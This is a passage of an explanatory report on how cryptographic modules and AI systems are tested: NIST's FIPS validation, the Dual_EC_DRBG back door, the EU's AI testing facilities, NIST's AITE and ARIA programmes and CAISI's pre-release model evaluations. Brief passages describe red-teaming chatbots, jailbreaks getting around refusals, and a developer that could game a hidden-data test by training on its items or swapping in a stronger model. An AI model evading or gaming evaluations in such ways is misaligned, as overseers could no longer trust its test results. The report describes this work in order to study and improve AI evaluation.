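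The queue has since shrunk. On 30 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* contained 181 modules. Only 13 of the 172 it named were waiting for a reviewer, and nine had joined the queue within the previous five weeks. More than 60 were under review, the longest since 30 July. Most vendors now seem to wait weeks for a reviewer, though they still face months of review and corrections. NIST made some of this progress while losing staff. The laboratory that houses the programme lost about 89 people in 2025 and had 289 left. David Hawes, the programme's manager, told an advisory board that the queue would be even shorter if they had stayed. His long-term aim is to validate modules in days. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, by Celi, Calis and colleagues, describes a project to replace long written reports with structured evidence that computers can check.

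Software can change while it waits to be validated. The encryption module of the programming language Go was already waiting for review in May 2025, and the review began on 4 December 2025, according to *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) by Geomys, the company that submitted the module. The module had its certificate by 6 May 2026, and Geomys announced that the next version was already on the government's list. Buyers who wanted a validated module had to use the older version.

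The certificate is also narrower than a buyer might expect. NIST's *Certificate #5247*, which covers the Go module until April 2031, applies only when the module runs in its approved mode, and does not guarantee the minimum strength of the keys it generates. NIST adds caveats about key strength when a module gets its randomness from outside, for example from the operating system.

### A weak algorithm, correctly implemented

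Validation takes the specification as given. If the specification is bad, a perfect implementation of it is bad too.

In 2006 NIST published a standard with several methods for generating random numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is very hard. The generator keeps a secret number s. To produce an output, it multiplies Q by s, drops 16 bits from the first coordinate of the result, and releases the rest. To get its next secret number, it multiplies P by s and takes the first coordinate of the result.

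Suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. She sees one output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, one of which gives the point sQ. She multiplies each candidate point by d. For the correct one, d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which gives her the generator's next secret number. She identifies the correct candidate by checking her guesses against a further output. From then on she can predict every number the generator produces, and therefore the keys that other software makes from those numbers.

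Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. The standard did not explain where Q had come from, so whoever chose it could have started with d. In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had put a back door in the generator, though nobody has published d. NIST advised people to stop using the generator that month and dropped it from its recommendations in 2014.

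By then NIST had validated many products that contained it. The algorithm tests gave an implementation a starting value and checked the numbers it produced, so a faithful copy of the flawed method passed. The standard required vendors who wanted validation to use the published points, so a cautious vendor could not substitute its own Q. The tests also missed an ordinary bug in OpenSSL's validated version that stopped the generator from working at all in normal use.

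A weakness need not be deliberate. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Even a flawless implementation of that cryptography would have these weaknesses.

### No specification for a chatbot

Nobody has written a specification that gives the right reply to every message a bank's chatbot might receive, and there are no records to check the replies against, as there are in face recognition. If a customer asks whether she should take out a second mortgage, several replies may be good and many bad.

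A tester can still find questions with fixed answers, such as sums, and mark them as strictly as an AES test, but it is hard to draw conclusions from the results about other questions. Every AES encryption goes through the same few published operations, so a mistake in one of them usually makes a large share of the outputs wrong, and a modest number of tests will reveal it. A model that gets 1,000 sums right may still give dangerous advice about debt. The tester has no list of the model's parts and cannot tell which parts the two tasks share.

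## The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities

The European Union pays for AI products to be tested in the places where people will use them, such as hospitals, farms, factories and city streets, whereas NIST tests face recognition software on its own computers. Four networks of Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs) began work in January 2023: agrifoodTEF for farming and food, TEF-Health for healthcare, AI-MATTERS for manufacturing and CitCom.ai for cities. A company that makes AI software or robots can take a nearly finished product to one of these networks for testing or advice, usually at a reduced price if the company is small.

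### Existing laboratories with new money

Each network has a budget of €40 million to €60 million, and the four together have over €220 million, according to the European Commission. Half of this comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. The rest comes from national and regional governments, other EU funds and the partners' own resources, according to European Digital Innovation Hubs' *Testing and Experimentation Facilities*. *AI for Smart cities* (Lhoas, 2024) reports that CitCom.ai has €40 million for 11 countries from January 2023 to December 2027. TEF-Health has €60 million for 53 partners at 32 sites in ten countries.

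The EU used this money to extend facilities that hospitals, universities and research institutes already had, rather than to build new testing centres. The grants cover robots and computers but not buildings. Under the Commission's guidance to applicants, which Charité reproduces, a network's main centres, called nodes, should offer the full range of services. Smaller sites, called satellites, let companies test in other conditions, for example on a particular kind of farm. One health node might specialise in cancer and another in care for old people. The Commission planned to give each node about €5 million over the whole project, matched by national sources, and to fund at most one node per country in each sector.

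The networks accept only products at "technology readiness levels" 6 to 8, on a nine-level scale of how close a technology is to everyday use. A robot that carries medicines around a hospital, for example, is an idea or a laboratory experiment at the lowest levels. At level 6 a prototype works in realistic conditions, such as a mock ward, and at level 7 it works in a real hospital. At level 8 the finished robot has passed its tests, and at level 9 hospitals use it routinely. A product at level 6 will probably change before it goes on sale, so a test report from a TEF may describe a version that no customer ever uses.

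### From application to report

Suppose a 12-person company in Ghent has written software that marks possible fractures on X-rays. It works well on images from one hospital, and the company wants to know whether it works elsewhere.

To get a discount from TEF-Health, a company must be established in the EU or the wider European Economic Area (EEA) and meet the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized company, which requires fewer than 250 employees. It must not have received more than €300,000 in state aid over the previous three financial years. Nobody outside the EEA, such as an American investor, may own shares in it. TEF-Health relies on the company's signed declarations that it meets these conditions, and on the company's word that its software has reached level 6.

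Expert evaluators then score the application on six criteria. The scores run from 1 to 7, but evaluators may not give a 4, so they cannot choose the middle. The Ghent company might get these scores:

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Weighted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty and a realistic timeline | 15 per cent | 5 | 0.75 |
| Unmet medical need | 10 per cent | 6 | 0.60 |
| Soundness of the AI system | 15 per cent | 6 | 0.90 |
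| Fit with the services on offer | 25 per cent | 7 | 1.75 |
| Prospect of a higher readiness level | 20 per cent | 6 | 1.20 |
| Budget and financial record | 15 per cent | 5 | 0.75 |
| Total | 100 per cent | | 5.95 |

The total of 5.95 out of 7 helps determine whether TEF-Health supports the company. It is a weak measure of how well the software finds fractures, because only 15 per cent of the score depends on whether the AI system is sound, while 45 per cent depends on how much TEF-Health could do for the company.

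The evaluation takes about 45 working days. TEF-Health then shows the application and its score to the hospitals and laboratories that provide the services, and they choose which applicants to work with. An interested laboratory sends the company a quotation, and the two sign a contract directly. If a laboratory has more applicants than it can handle, it serves them in order of arrival. The company keeps ownership of its software and anything it invents during the tests, and it keeps control of any images it supplies.

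The discounted prices vary widely:

| Service | Provider | Discounted price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review of how a company develops its AI | LNE, France | €1,500–3,500 |
| Performance test on a dataset | LNE, France | €6,000–12,000 |
| Test of a surgical robot's functions | Lyon's public hospitals | €5,000–15,000 |
| Hire of a simulated operating room | Lyon's public hospitals | €1,800 |
| Attempted break-in to test computer security | RISE, Sweden | €90–130 an hour |

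Larger companies pay the full list price, which is €5,000 to €10,000 for the first service in the table, according to TEF-Health's *Consulting the Conception, Development and Evaluation Process of AI Systems*. A small company pays about a third as much for that service. The discount counts as state aid, so if the Ghent company pays €2,500 for a review with a list price of €8,000, it uses up €5,500 of its €300,000 allowance. The Commission originally expected small companies to pay nothing, but most TEF-Health prices start above zero.

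When the work is finished, the company and the laboratory each fill in an evaluation form. The company receives the test report and a statement of the aid it has had. The Commission and the national governments that share the cost receive periodic summaries of the services delivered.

### The first TEF-Health service: a review on paper

TEF-Health's first client was Median Technologies, a French company with about 230 employees at the end of 2022. Its eyonis unit develops AI software that analyses medical images for signs of cancer. The software is in class IIb, the second-highest of the EU's four risk classes for medical devices, so Median needs approval from an independent body before selling it.

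LNE, France's national laboratory for measurement and testing, provided the service. TEF-Health's *Success story* describes the process. LNE first read Median's documents, including its design papers, risk analysis and plan for evaluating the software. It noted where information was missing and prepared questions. It then met the developers in sessions much like a certification audit, with questions based on a standard for AI development that LNE had published in 2021. Median then received a report on the strengths and weaknesses of its development process.

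LNE could do this without running the software. It relied on documents and conversations with staff, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. By contrast, when NIST tests face recognition, it has a working copy of the software but no account of how the company made it. A reviewer in LNE's position might discover that a company had never planned to test its software on images from older scanners, but someone would have to run the software to find out how many tumours it misses on those images.

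The review was also meant to prepare Median for certification, which LNE itself offers. Small companies can get a TEF discount on LNE's certification of AI development processes. If LNE certified a company it had advised, it would be judging changes that its own report had prompted. A separate certifier would avoid this problem but would have to learn about the company from scratch.

### Testing with data, robots and bicycles

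Other services involve running the product. For the performance test in the table above, LNE runs the client's software on a dataset that it has created for the test or obtained from a partner, then measures the results and analyses how the software behaves. TEF-Health describes this as difficult for developers to do alone, because they have to find suitable data, design the test and interpret the results. For the Ghent company, the test would show whether the software can find fractures in images from other hospitals. LNE could do most of this testing with black-box access, as NIST does.

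In Sweden, researchers test a client's model on data from outside the company, using a secure computer system run by the Karolinska Institute, a medical university. The company gets a report that it can show to customers and investors. As in a NIST evaluation, the developer does not supply the data. But NIST keeps developers away from its test, while the Swedish researchers work with the company on theirs, and TEF-Health advertises the report as a way to "build trust and confidence among stakeholders".

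The cases listed by TEF-Health (2026) are varied. The company Health Force spent two months in a Portuguese hospital group trying to show that AI could take over routine paperwork without changing how staff worked. Another company, AllyArm, sought help with the clinical evaluation of a robotic support for the arms of people with severe movement disorders. Researchers also compared several models that track a person's breathing, both when the person was still and when they moved a lot, because a model that works on a motionless patient may fail on a restless one.

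CitCom.ai supported a trial in Mechelen, a Belgian city that wanted to make cycling safer. The city invited companies to try out their products on its streets as part of a public procurement. One Belgian company, XenomatiX, mapped more than 50 kilometres of cycle routes with cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The city can use the resulting detailed map to decide which stretches to repair first, according to *Rethinking AI for Cities through CitCom.ai*, an article on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium. Since Mechelen was a possible customer, the trial was closer to second-party testing than to an independent evaluation.

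The article does not give an error rate for the map, such as how many potholes it missed. In May 2026 a reader, Remy Wehrung, asked how the organisers had designed the trial, whether cyclists and other residents had taken part, and how CitCom.ai protects personal data and handles cyberattacks. Thomas De Meester replied for CitCom.ai in July. He agreed that these questions matter, said the network's partners have the expertise to deal with them, and referred readers to its catalogue of services. He added that the most valuable result of a test is often a better idea of whether a product is suitable, and under what conditions. He did not describe how anyone had checked the map in Mechelen.

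### What companies ask for

Researchers who studied 26 CitCom.ai experiments sorted the network's services into seven categories and linked each to an older kind of facility. Technical testbeds, where engineers check how a system performs, were clearly the most popular. Three categories typical of "living labs", where people try a product in everyday surroundings, came next. Services connected with regulatory sandboxes were the least popular, which the researchers attributed to sandboxes still being in development. CitCom.ai has since added a sandbox portal to its website.

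Much of what the health network, TEF-Health, offers is advice. Of the 16 services that the Italian university Politecnico di Milano provides through the network, 11 are consultancy, three concern virtual databases and only two take place in physical laboratories. TEF-Health's price list also includes partner searches, business planning, medical writing, gene sequencing and the hire of MRI scanners. A small medical company may need all of these, but the size of the catalogue overstates how much AI testing the network does.

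*Citcom and the case for AI Testing Facilities* (Schaj and Coelho, 2026) reports that CitCom.ai had run more than 180 experiments at 15 sites by February 2026. That is about 12 per site in three years. If the network had spent its €40 million evenly, it would have used about €25 million by then, or just under €140,000 per experiment. This estimate is rough because some of the money bought equipment that later clients will use and some paid for services other than experiments. The number of experiments also doesn't show whether any of the products improved or reached customers. However, the European Commission (2024) pointed out in its reply to the EU's auditors that the Digital Europe Programme has official indicators for the use of the facilities and the resulting uptake of AI.

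### A service for willing companies

The strongest argument for the TEFs is that small companies could not set up such tests themselves. The Ghent company cannot build an operating room or collect X-rays from a dozen hospitals, but it can pay a few thousand euros to use someone else's. CoordinaTEF, an EU-funded project that coordinates the four networks, makes this argument in *Europe's AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities at the European AI Innovation Month*. Futurium's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities* adds that Europe is good at research but has trouble turning it into products.

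Tests in real places can also reveal faults that tests on a dataset would miss. A delivery robot may recognise every obstacle in a set of photographs and still get stuck in a corridor full of beds and visitors. In its guidance, the Commission encourages the networks to let the people who will use a product, such as nurses or farmers, help choose what to test. A TEF can test the camera, the lighting and the officer at the screen together, none of which NIST's face recognition evaluations cover.

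When the networks started, a press release from FIWARE, a foundation that promotes open-source software for cities and industry, compared them to Euro NCAP, the programme that crash-tests new cars. Euro NCAP publishes a star rating for each car, so buyers can compare models and a manufacturer cannot hide a bad result. A TEF, however, gives its report only to the company that ordered it, which can show a good report to investors and withhold a bad one. Few companies would agree to have a failure published, and TEF-Health calls its own published cases "success stories", so such cases are a poor guide to how often products fail.

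The Commission never intended the TEFs to be judges or to replace certification bodies. Under its guidance, expertise in ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, is welcome where useful but not required. A TEF cannot ban a product or require changes to it. It can provide the equipment and staff for a regulatory sandbox, but a national authority supervises the sandbox.

Companies use the facilities voluntarily, so they have good reason to be open. Median let LNE read its risk analysis and question its developers, which no face recognition company has to do for NIST. But a company that suspects its product is unsafe can stay away. A regulator who wants to examine such a product needs testers who can work without the company's consent, and the EU AI Act provides for separate testing bodies to support market regulators.

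Even a willing client cannot give a TEF access to model internals it does not have. If the Ghent company used a rented language model to write up its findings for the doctor, the TEF would have to judge that part of the product from its outputs, like the tester of the bank's chatbot.

### The auditors' criticisms

The European Court of Auditors (2024), which checks how the EU spends its money, examined whether the Commission had set up the facilities on time and coordinated them well, but did not assess the quality of the facilities' tests.

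The auditors found that the programme had started late and was far smaller than planned. In 2018 the EU had planned to spend €1.5 billion from its budget on testing facilities. By the time of the audit the Commission had committed €110.8 million, about 7 per cent of that. The law that set up the Digital Europe Programme also suggested facilities for finance, transport, earth monitoring and security, but the Commission had not invited applications for any of them.

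The networks also spent more than a year setting up their platforms, and AI-MATTERS expected to be fully operational for only three of its five years. The Commission replied that the facilities had been fully operational since March 2024 and that their benefits would appear over the following months and years. Counting from that date, a network that runs until December 2027 would have nearly four years of full service.

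Small companies could also have trouble finding the right facility. The TEFs had no common online catalogue, and companies in the 11 member states without a site were less likely to hear about them. The auditors recommended a single access point for all EU-funded AI facilities by mid-2026.

The Commission accepted this and proposed that the European Digital Innovation Hubs, a network of regional advice centres, should direct companies to the right place. The hubs are close to companies all over Europe, but their main job is to help businesses try out technology before they buy it, while the TEFs help the businesses that make it. Some participants at a workshop that the European Commission (2020) held before the launch were already unsure how the hubs and the TEFs would differ.

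The EU has also funded CoordinaTEF, which looks for problems that the four networks share and tries to prevent duplicated work, according to Adra's *CoordinaTEF*. Its website now links to all four networks' catalogues and has a common helpdesk. This partly provides what the auditors wanted, but companies seeking a TEF-Health discount must still apply through that network's own platform.

### Energy, and the end of the subsidies

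The EU has begun to extend the model to energy. CORDIS's *AI Testing and Experimentation Facility (TEF) for the energy sector* sets out a 2024 call for proposals for a facility that would build on existing sites, be open to all companies and closely involve the technology's users. Energy companies have particular reason to want such a facility because they can hardly try out untested software on a power grid that supplies real customers.

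The future of the original networks is less certain. Funding for TEF-Health and CitCom.ai ends in December 2027, and TEF-Health will stop taking applications for discounted services by then. The Commission required every applicant to run a network to have a business plan for the years after EU funding. It would let the networks make a profit in those years, ideally to reinvest in their services. The four networks scheduled a joint discussion of their long-term sustainability for 18 November 2026.

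Without a subsidy from elsewhere, the Ghent company would have to pay the full price, which is about three times the discounted price for LNE's review. The laboratories would also depend more on their clients' fees, which would give them a reason to avoid critical reports that might displease clients. In cryptography, where vendors also pay the laboratories, government reviewers check the reports before issuing a certificate. A TEF report doesn't lead to a certificate, so the client has to judge for itself how thorough the laboratory has been.

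## NIST's tests of general AI models on hidden data

On 27 July 2026 NIST announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) (NIST, 2026), a programme to test general AI models on data that their developers have never seen. NIST has long tested face recognition software this way. According to the programme's home page, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the evaluation period was to begin in August. The first tests are for vision language models, which take in pictures and text and reply in text. Face recognition software is built for one task, but the same vision language model can read a menu, describe a photograph or explain a chart.

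### Data providers and model providers

An organisation can take part in AITE as a data provider or a model provider. A data provider gives NIST a dataset that nobody else can get, along with a task to perform on it. A model provider submits a model.

As a data provider, the bank with the chatbot might supply 2,000 old customer enquiries, each marked with the department that dealt with it, and ask how well the leading models sort them. The bank would get the results without running the test itself. The model providers would see how their models compare with others on the same data and metric, which most of the technical reports in Türkoğlu's survey don't show. A company that both supplied the data for a test and entered a model would know the answers, so NIST has to keep those two roles apart within each test.

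NIST treats both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that officials must protect even though it is not secret. It wants AITE to eventually be secure enough for government operational data in the same category.

NIST's road map (2026) divides the programme into four phases but gives no dates. In the first, NIST will accept very few new tests and models while it practises working with outsiders. In the second, it will accept a few more to widen the range of tasks. It plans to take large numbers in the third phase and keep expanding AITE in the fourth until it is fully automated and has hundreds of tasks or datasets. NIST will choose the early data providers by how useful their tests would be and how easy they are to add. It will test models in the order they arrive.

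NIST publishes the scores on a leaderboard with each model's name and a measure of uncertainty. NIST's *AITE Overview* says the agency will post results for all submitted systems, identify the organisations that submitted them, and update its summary reports at least once a year. A company that enters therefore can't hide a bad score, whereas it could hide a bad report from one of the EU's testing facilities. But companies can decide not to enter, and a bad score has no official consequence. Many buyers of face recognition software expect a NIST evaluation, but AITE is too new to have that influence.

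### The first three tests

NIST launched AITE with results for one model, an open-source release from autumn 2025 that it calls Example Model 1. On 14 August 2026 this was still the only model in NIST's *AITE Test Results*. NIST dates the test data to April 2026, after the model's release, so the model is unlikely to have trained on them.

In all three tests a lower score is better. The last column shows what a system could score by ignoring the pictures and always giving the same answer:

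| Test | Trials | Metric | Example Model 1 (95 per cent interval) | Same answer every time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantum dot control | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 or less |
| Genome variant curation | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) | 0.50 |
| Public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) | 1.00 |

Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons, and engineers hope to build quantum computers from them. To set one up, an engineer adjusts voltages and reads the effect from a diagram. NIST (2026) specifies a test in which the model sees part of such a diagram and gives the probability that it shows no dot, a single dot or a double dot. NIST gets the correct answers from an algorithm based on the physics of the device, and four experts independently checked them.

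Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. Suppose the diagram shows a single dot, so the correct answer is 0, 1, 0. A model that answers 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 has squared differences of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, which average about 0.05. A model that gives a wrong answer a probability of 1 scores 0.67. Example Model 1 scored 0.27, which is worse than the 0.22 or less it would have scored by giving each option a probability of one third regardless of the diagram.

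The genome test covers variants, which are places where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence. Software that looks for variants makes mistakes, so experts check its findings against images of the sequencing data. In NIST's test (2026), the model gets one of these images and a list of supposed variants, and decides whether the whole list is right. NIST chose difficult regions of the genome for this test.

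The average error rate is the mean of the share of wrong lists the model accepts and the share of correct lists it rejects, so a model can't get a good score by always giving the more common answer. If 90 per cent of the lists were correct, a model that accepted everything would be right 90 per cent of the time, but its average error rate would be 0.50, the same as for tossing a coin. Example Model 1 again did worse than chance.

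For the public safety test, NIST (2026) took three frames from each of several scripted videos, mostly filmed from a distance. The model must decide whether the frames show an event that needs a response. The detection cost combines missed events and false alarms, weighted by how much each matters and how often events happen. NIST assumes that one scene in 100 contains an event, and it treats a false alarm as 20 times as serious as a miss. The cost is scaled so that a system that never raises an alarm scores 1, which makes it equal to the miss rate plus 1,980 times the false alarm rate (20 × 99).

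These weights penalize false alarms very heavily. A system that caught every event but raised one false alarm in every 1,980 quiet scenes would score 1, the same as a system that is switched off. NIST's own reason for the test is that a slow response can lead to deaths. If NIST had treated a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the multiplier would be about 5 instead of 1,980, and the same system would have an almost perfect score. A police force choosing a model from the leaderboard would need to know whether it agrees with NIST about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

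It is also unclear how well Example Model 1 did on this test. NIST labels its score of 0.069 only as a detection cost, without saying whether the cost is adjusted. If it is, the model missed about 7 per cent of events and raised no false alarms, because even one would have added at least 0.66 to the cost. If it is not, the model's cost was about seven times that of a system that never raises an alarm, which would score 0.01.

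All three tasks have definite answers that a computer can mark, as in face recognition. NIST has so far avoided the harder problem of judging open-ended replies, such as a chatbot's mortgage advice. It warns that results on AITE's tasks "should not be expected to be similar to new data and tasks", but adds in the programme's FAQ that some generalisation might be possible in some circumstances once there are many datasets and tasks.

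### Where the model runs

NIST has not explained in AITE's road map, FAQ or test specifications whether the developer of a closed commercial model has to hand the model over. It accepts any model that "can adhere to the API", which could mean an interface over the internet. But NIST also uses "API" for the functions in a face recognition library, which it runs on its own computers. Its promise to protect submitted models suggests that it expects to receive copies of at least some. The participation agreement that every entrant has to accept may say whether this is required. The question hardly arose for Example Model 1, because an open-source model can run on the tester's own machines.

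If NIST requires a copy of the model, companies that guard their models' weights closely may decline to take part. If NIST instead sends its questions to the developer's servers, the developer receives the 641 quantum dot diagrams. The diagrams would not include the correct answers, but a few physicists could supply them, and the company could then train its next model on the diagrams. It could also do this by accident if it stores what users send and later trains on it.

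The developer might also notice hundreds of similar diagrams coming from one account and answer them with a stronger model than its customers get. NIST can rule this out in its face recognition tests because it runs the same file throughout.

The simplest protection is a contract in which the developer promises not to store the questions or train on them, though NIST would have trouble checking that the developer kept its promise. NIST could also send each developer only a small part of the data. If it sent 500 of the 10,000 genome images, the other 9,500 would stay hidden, but the margin of error on Example Model 1's score would grow from about one percentage point to about five.

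Another possibility is to compute on data that the computer cannot read. In one method, secure multi-party computation, NIST could split a secret number, say 7, into two parts, 19 and −12, and give one part to each of two computers. If the model's first step is to multiply by 3, the computers get 57 and −36. These add up to 21, the correct result, although neither computer received the 7. If the model's weights must also stay secret, the computers have to exchange messages to multiply, which makes the method very slow for a model with billions of weights. AgentScout (2026), a news site, reported in April that NIST's unit CAISI had agreed to work with OpenMined, an organisation that specialises in such techniques. NIST has not announced that AITE will use them.

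NIST did query models on their developers' servers in an earlier programme, ARIA. Under the *ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) Data Transfer Agreement*, a company kept its chatbot on its own servers and gave NIST the login details and software needed to connect to it. The company could record every test conversation, but it could not publish the testers' side, let people write the chatbot's replies, or let the chatbot learn from one session to the next. The agreement did not expressly forbid the company from training a later product on the recordings. This was less of a problem for ARIA than it would be for AITE, because many of ARIA's testers made up their own questions, so old recordings would not reveal what the next testers would ask.

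### ARIA: fixed questions, attackers and ordinary users

NIST announced ARIA in 2024 and ran a pilot in October and December of that year. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations entered seven applications. Each application did one or more of three jobs: telling people about television series without giving away the plot, planning meals, and planning trips.

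NIST chose these harmless tasks to represent more serious risks. A plot twist stood in for private or dangerous information that a chatbot should withhold. The meal planner had to respect people's allergies and preferences, and the travel-planning task tested whether a chatbot confidently states falsehoods, such as directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu.

NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, it asked them fixed questions, such as how to make hamburgers for a vegetarian. In red teaming, people tried to make an application fail, for example by getting it to reveal an ending. In field testing, people used an application for their own purposes, such as planning a trip they might take, and then filled in a questionnaire about it.

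Seven trained annotators then assessed 508 conversations. When they considered whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times (NIST, 2025). An application could break the rules by withholding permitted information as well as by giving out forbidden information. In a smaller set of judgements that NIST calls calibrated, there were 49 yeses and 218 noes. Neither set gives a failure rate for ordinary use, because some people in the conversations were trying to cause failures.

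NIST combined the annotators' judgements and the testers' questionnaires into risk scores from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst. It published three examples:

| | Travel planner (A) | TV guide (B) | Meal planner (C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed questions | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The three kinds of test gave quite different results, so a tester who had used only one would have judged each application differently. The travel planner looked almost faultless on the fixed questions but riskier when people used or attacked it. The meal planner did worst on the fixed questions, although there were only eight. Some were awkward, such as a request for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". The TV guide scored worse with ordinary users than with attackers.

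In these examples the overall score equals the worst of the three results. If it were their average, the meal planner's score would fall from 6.30 to 4.16. NIST makes such choices visible by arranging the scores in a measurement tree, a method that Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Branching Out*. Each score summarises the ones below it, so a reader can trace the 6.30 down to the questions that caused it. NIST warns against comparing the three applications with each other, since they did different jobs. Greenberg and colleagues add that the method does not yet handle uncertainty well enough for direct comparisons between models.

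Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible for ARIA, told GovCIO Media & Research in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is "often insufficient" to describe an AI system's performance. AITE still gives each model one main number per task, so a computer can mark 10,000 answers and rank the models. ARIA needed people to read the conversations, but it could examine how a chatbot responds to someone with a nut allergy.

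NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* planned the first full ARIA evaluation for spring 2025. In June 2026 the list of resources in NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* still covered only the pilot. On 18 September NIST published a manual that other organisations can use to plan and run such evaluations themselves. NIST's *Search Publications by* lists the manual under Amironesei, one of its authors.

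## The US government's tests of unreleased commercial models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST unit that tested DeepSeek's model in April 2026, also tests American companies' models before they go on sale. It does this under separate agreements with five companies, and the public sees only some of the results. By contrast, NIST's hidden-data programme is open to any organisation and publishes every score.

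### Five companies and voluntary agreements

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. In December 2024 its British counterpart, UK AISI, announced that the two institutes had tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release.

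The Trump administration kept the unit, renamed it and renegotiated the two agreements. On 5 May 2026 it added three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. By October the unit had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports. Trump had ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) covers the order's effects on NASA.

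The agreements are voluntary. A company can decline to submit a model, and CAISI cannot stop a release. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that neither the companies nor other federal agencies are legally required to listen to CAISI. It puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, roughly a sixth of the British institute's. It also reports that the Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency, removed details of the three new agreements from its website in May without explanation.

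### Testing a model without its safeguards

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part and send comments through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group CAISI convenes on AI and national security. CAISI can also test in classified settings, where an official could ask a model about a secret weapon design without showing the question to people who lack clearance.

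A refusal does not show what a model can do, as in the example of the bank's fraudulent email. Suppose a tester gives the public version of a model 100 tasks that involve breaking into a practice computer network. The model refuses 95 and completes four of the other five. The version without safeguards attempts all 100 and completes 60. A tester with only the public version might mistake the refusals for a lack of hacking skill.

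The difference matters because safeguards fail. Users find "jailbreaks", ways of wording a request so that the model answers when it should refuse. If a thief copies the weights, the developer's filters do not come with them, and the thief can train the model to stop refusing. The 60 tasks are therefore a better guide to the possible harm than the four. Testing both versions also lets CAISI measure how much protection the safeguards give and lets the developer strengthen them before release.

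The developer does not have to hand over the weights for any of this. It can run the special version on its own servers and let CAISI send in tasks. But CAISI then has to trust the developer's claim that the two versions are otherwise the same. CAISI also still sees only outputs, so if the model fails at a task, CAISI cannot be sure that the model was unable to do it.

### The DeepSeek evaluation in detail

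CAISI did not need an agreement to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights are public. It ran the model on rented cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. A tester with the weights can repeat a test years later on exactly the same model, and can remove the safeguards itself by training the model further.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five subjects. It compared DeepSeek V4 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The scores are percentages of tasks solved:

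| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench | Software | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | none | 46 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
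| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a working program in a different programming language. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles from a teaching platform at Arizona State University.

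CAISI combined the scores using item response theory, a method from school testing. It assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. CAISI then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure. DeepSeek V4 has 800 points, give or take 28. On a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6, with 999 points, has odds of 3 to 1, or a 75 per cent chance. GPT-5.5, with 1,260 points, has odds of about 13 to 1 on the same task, or a 93 per cent chance.

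CAISI got its eight-month lag by placing models on this scale by release date. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.

### How far to trust the eight months

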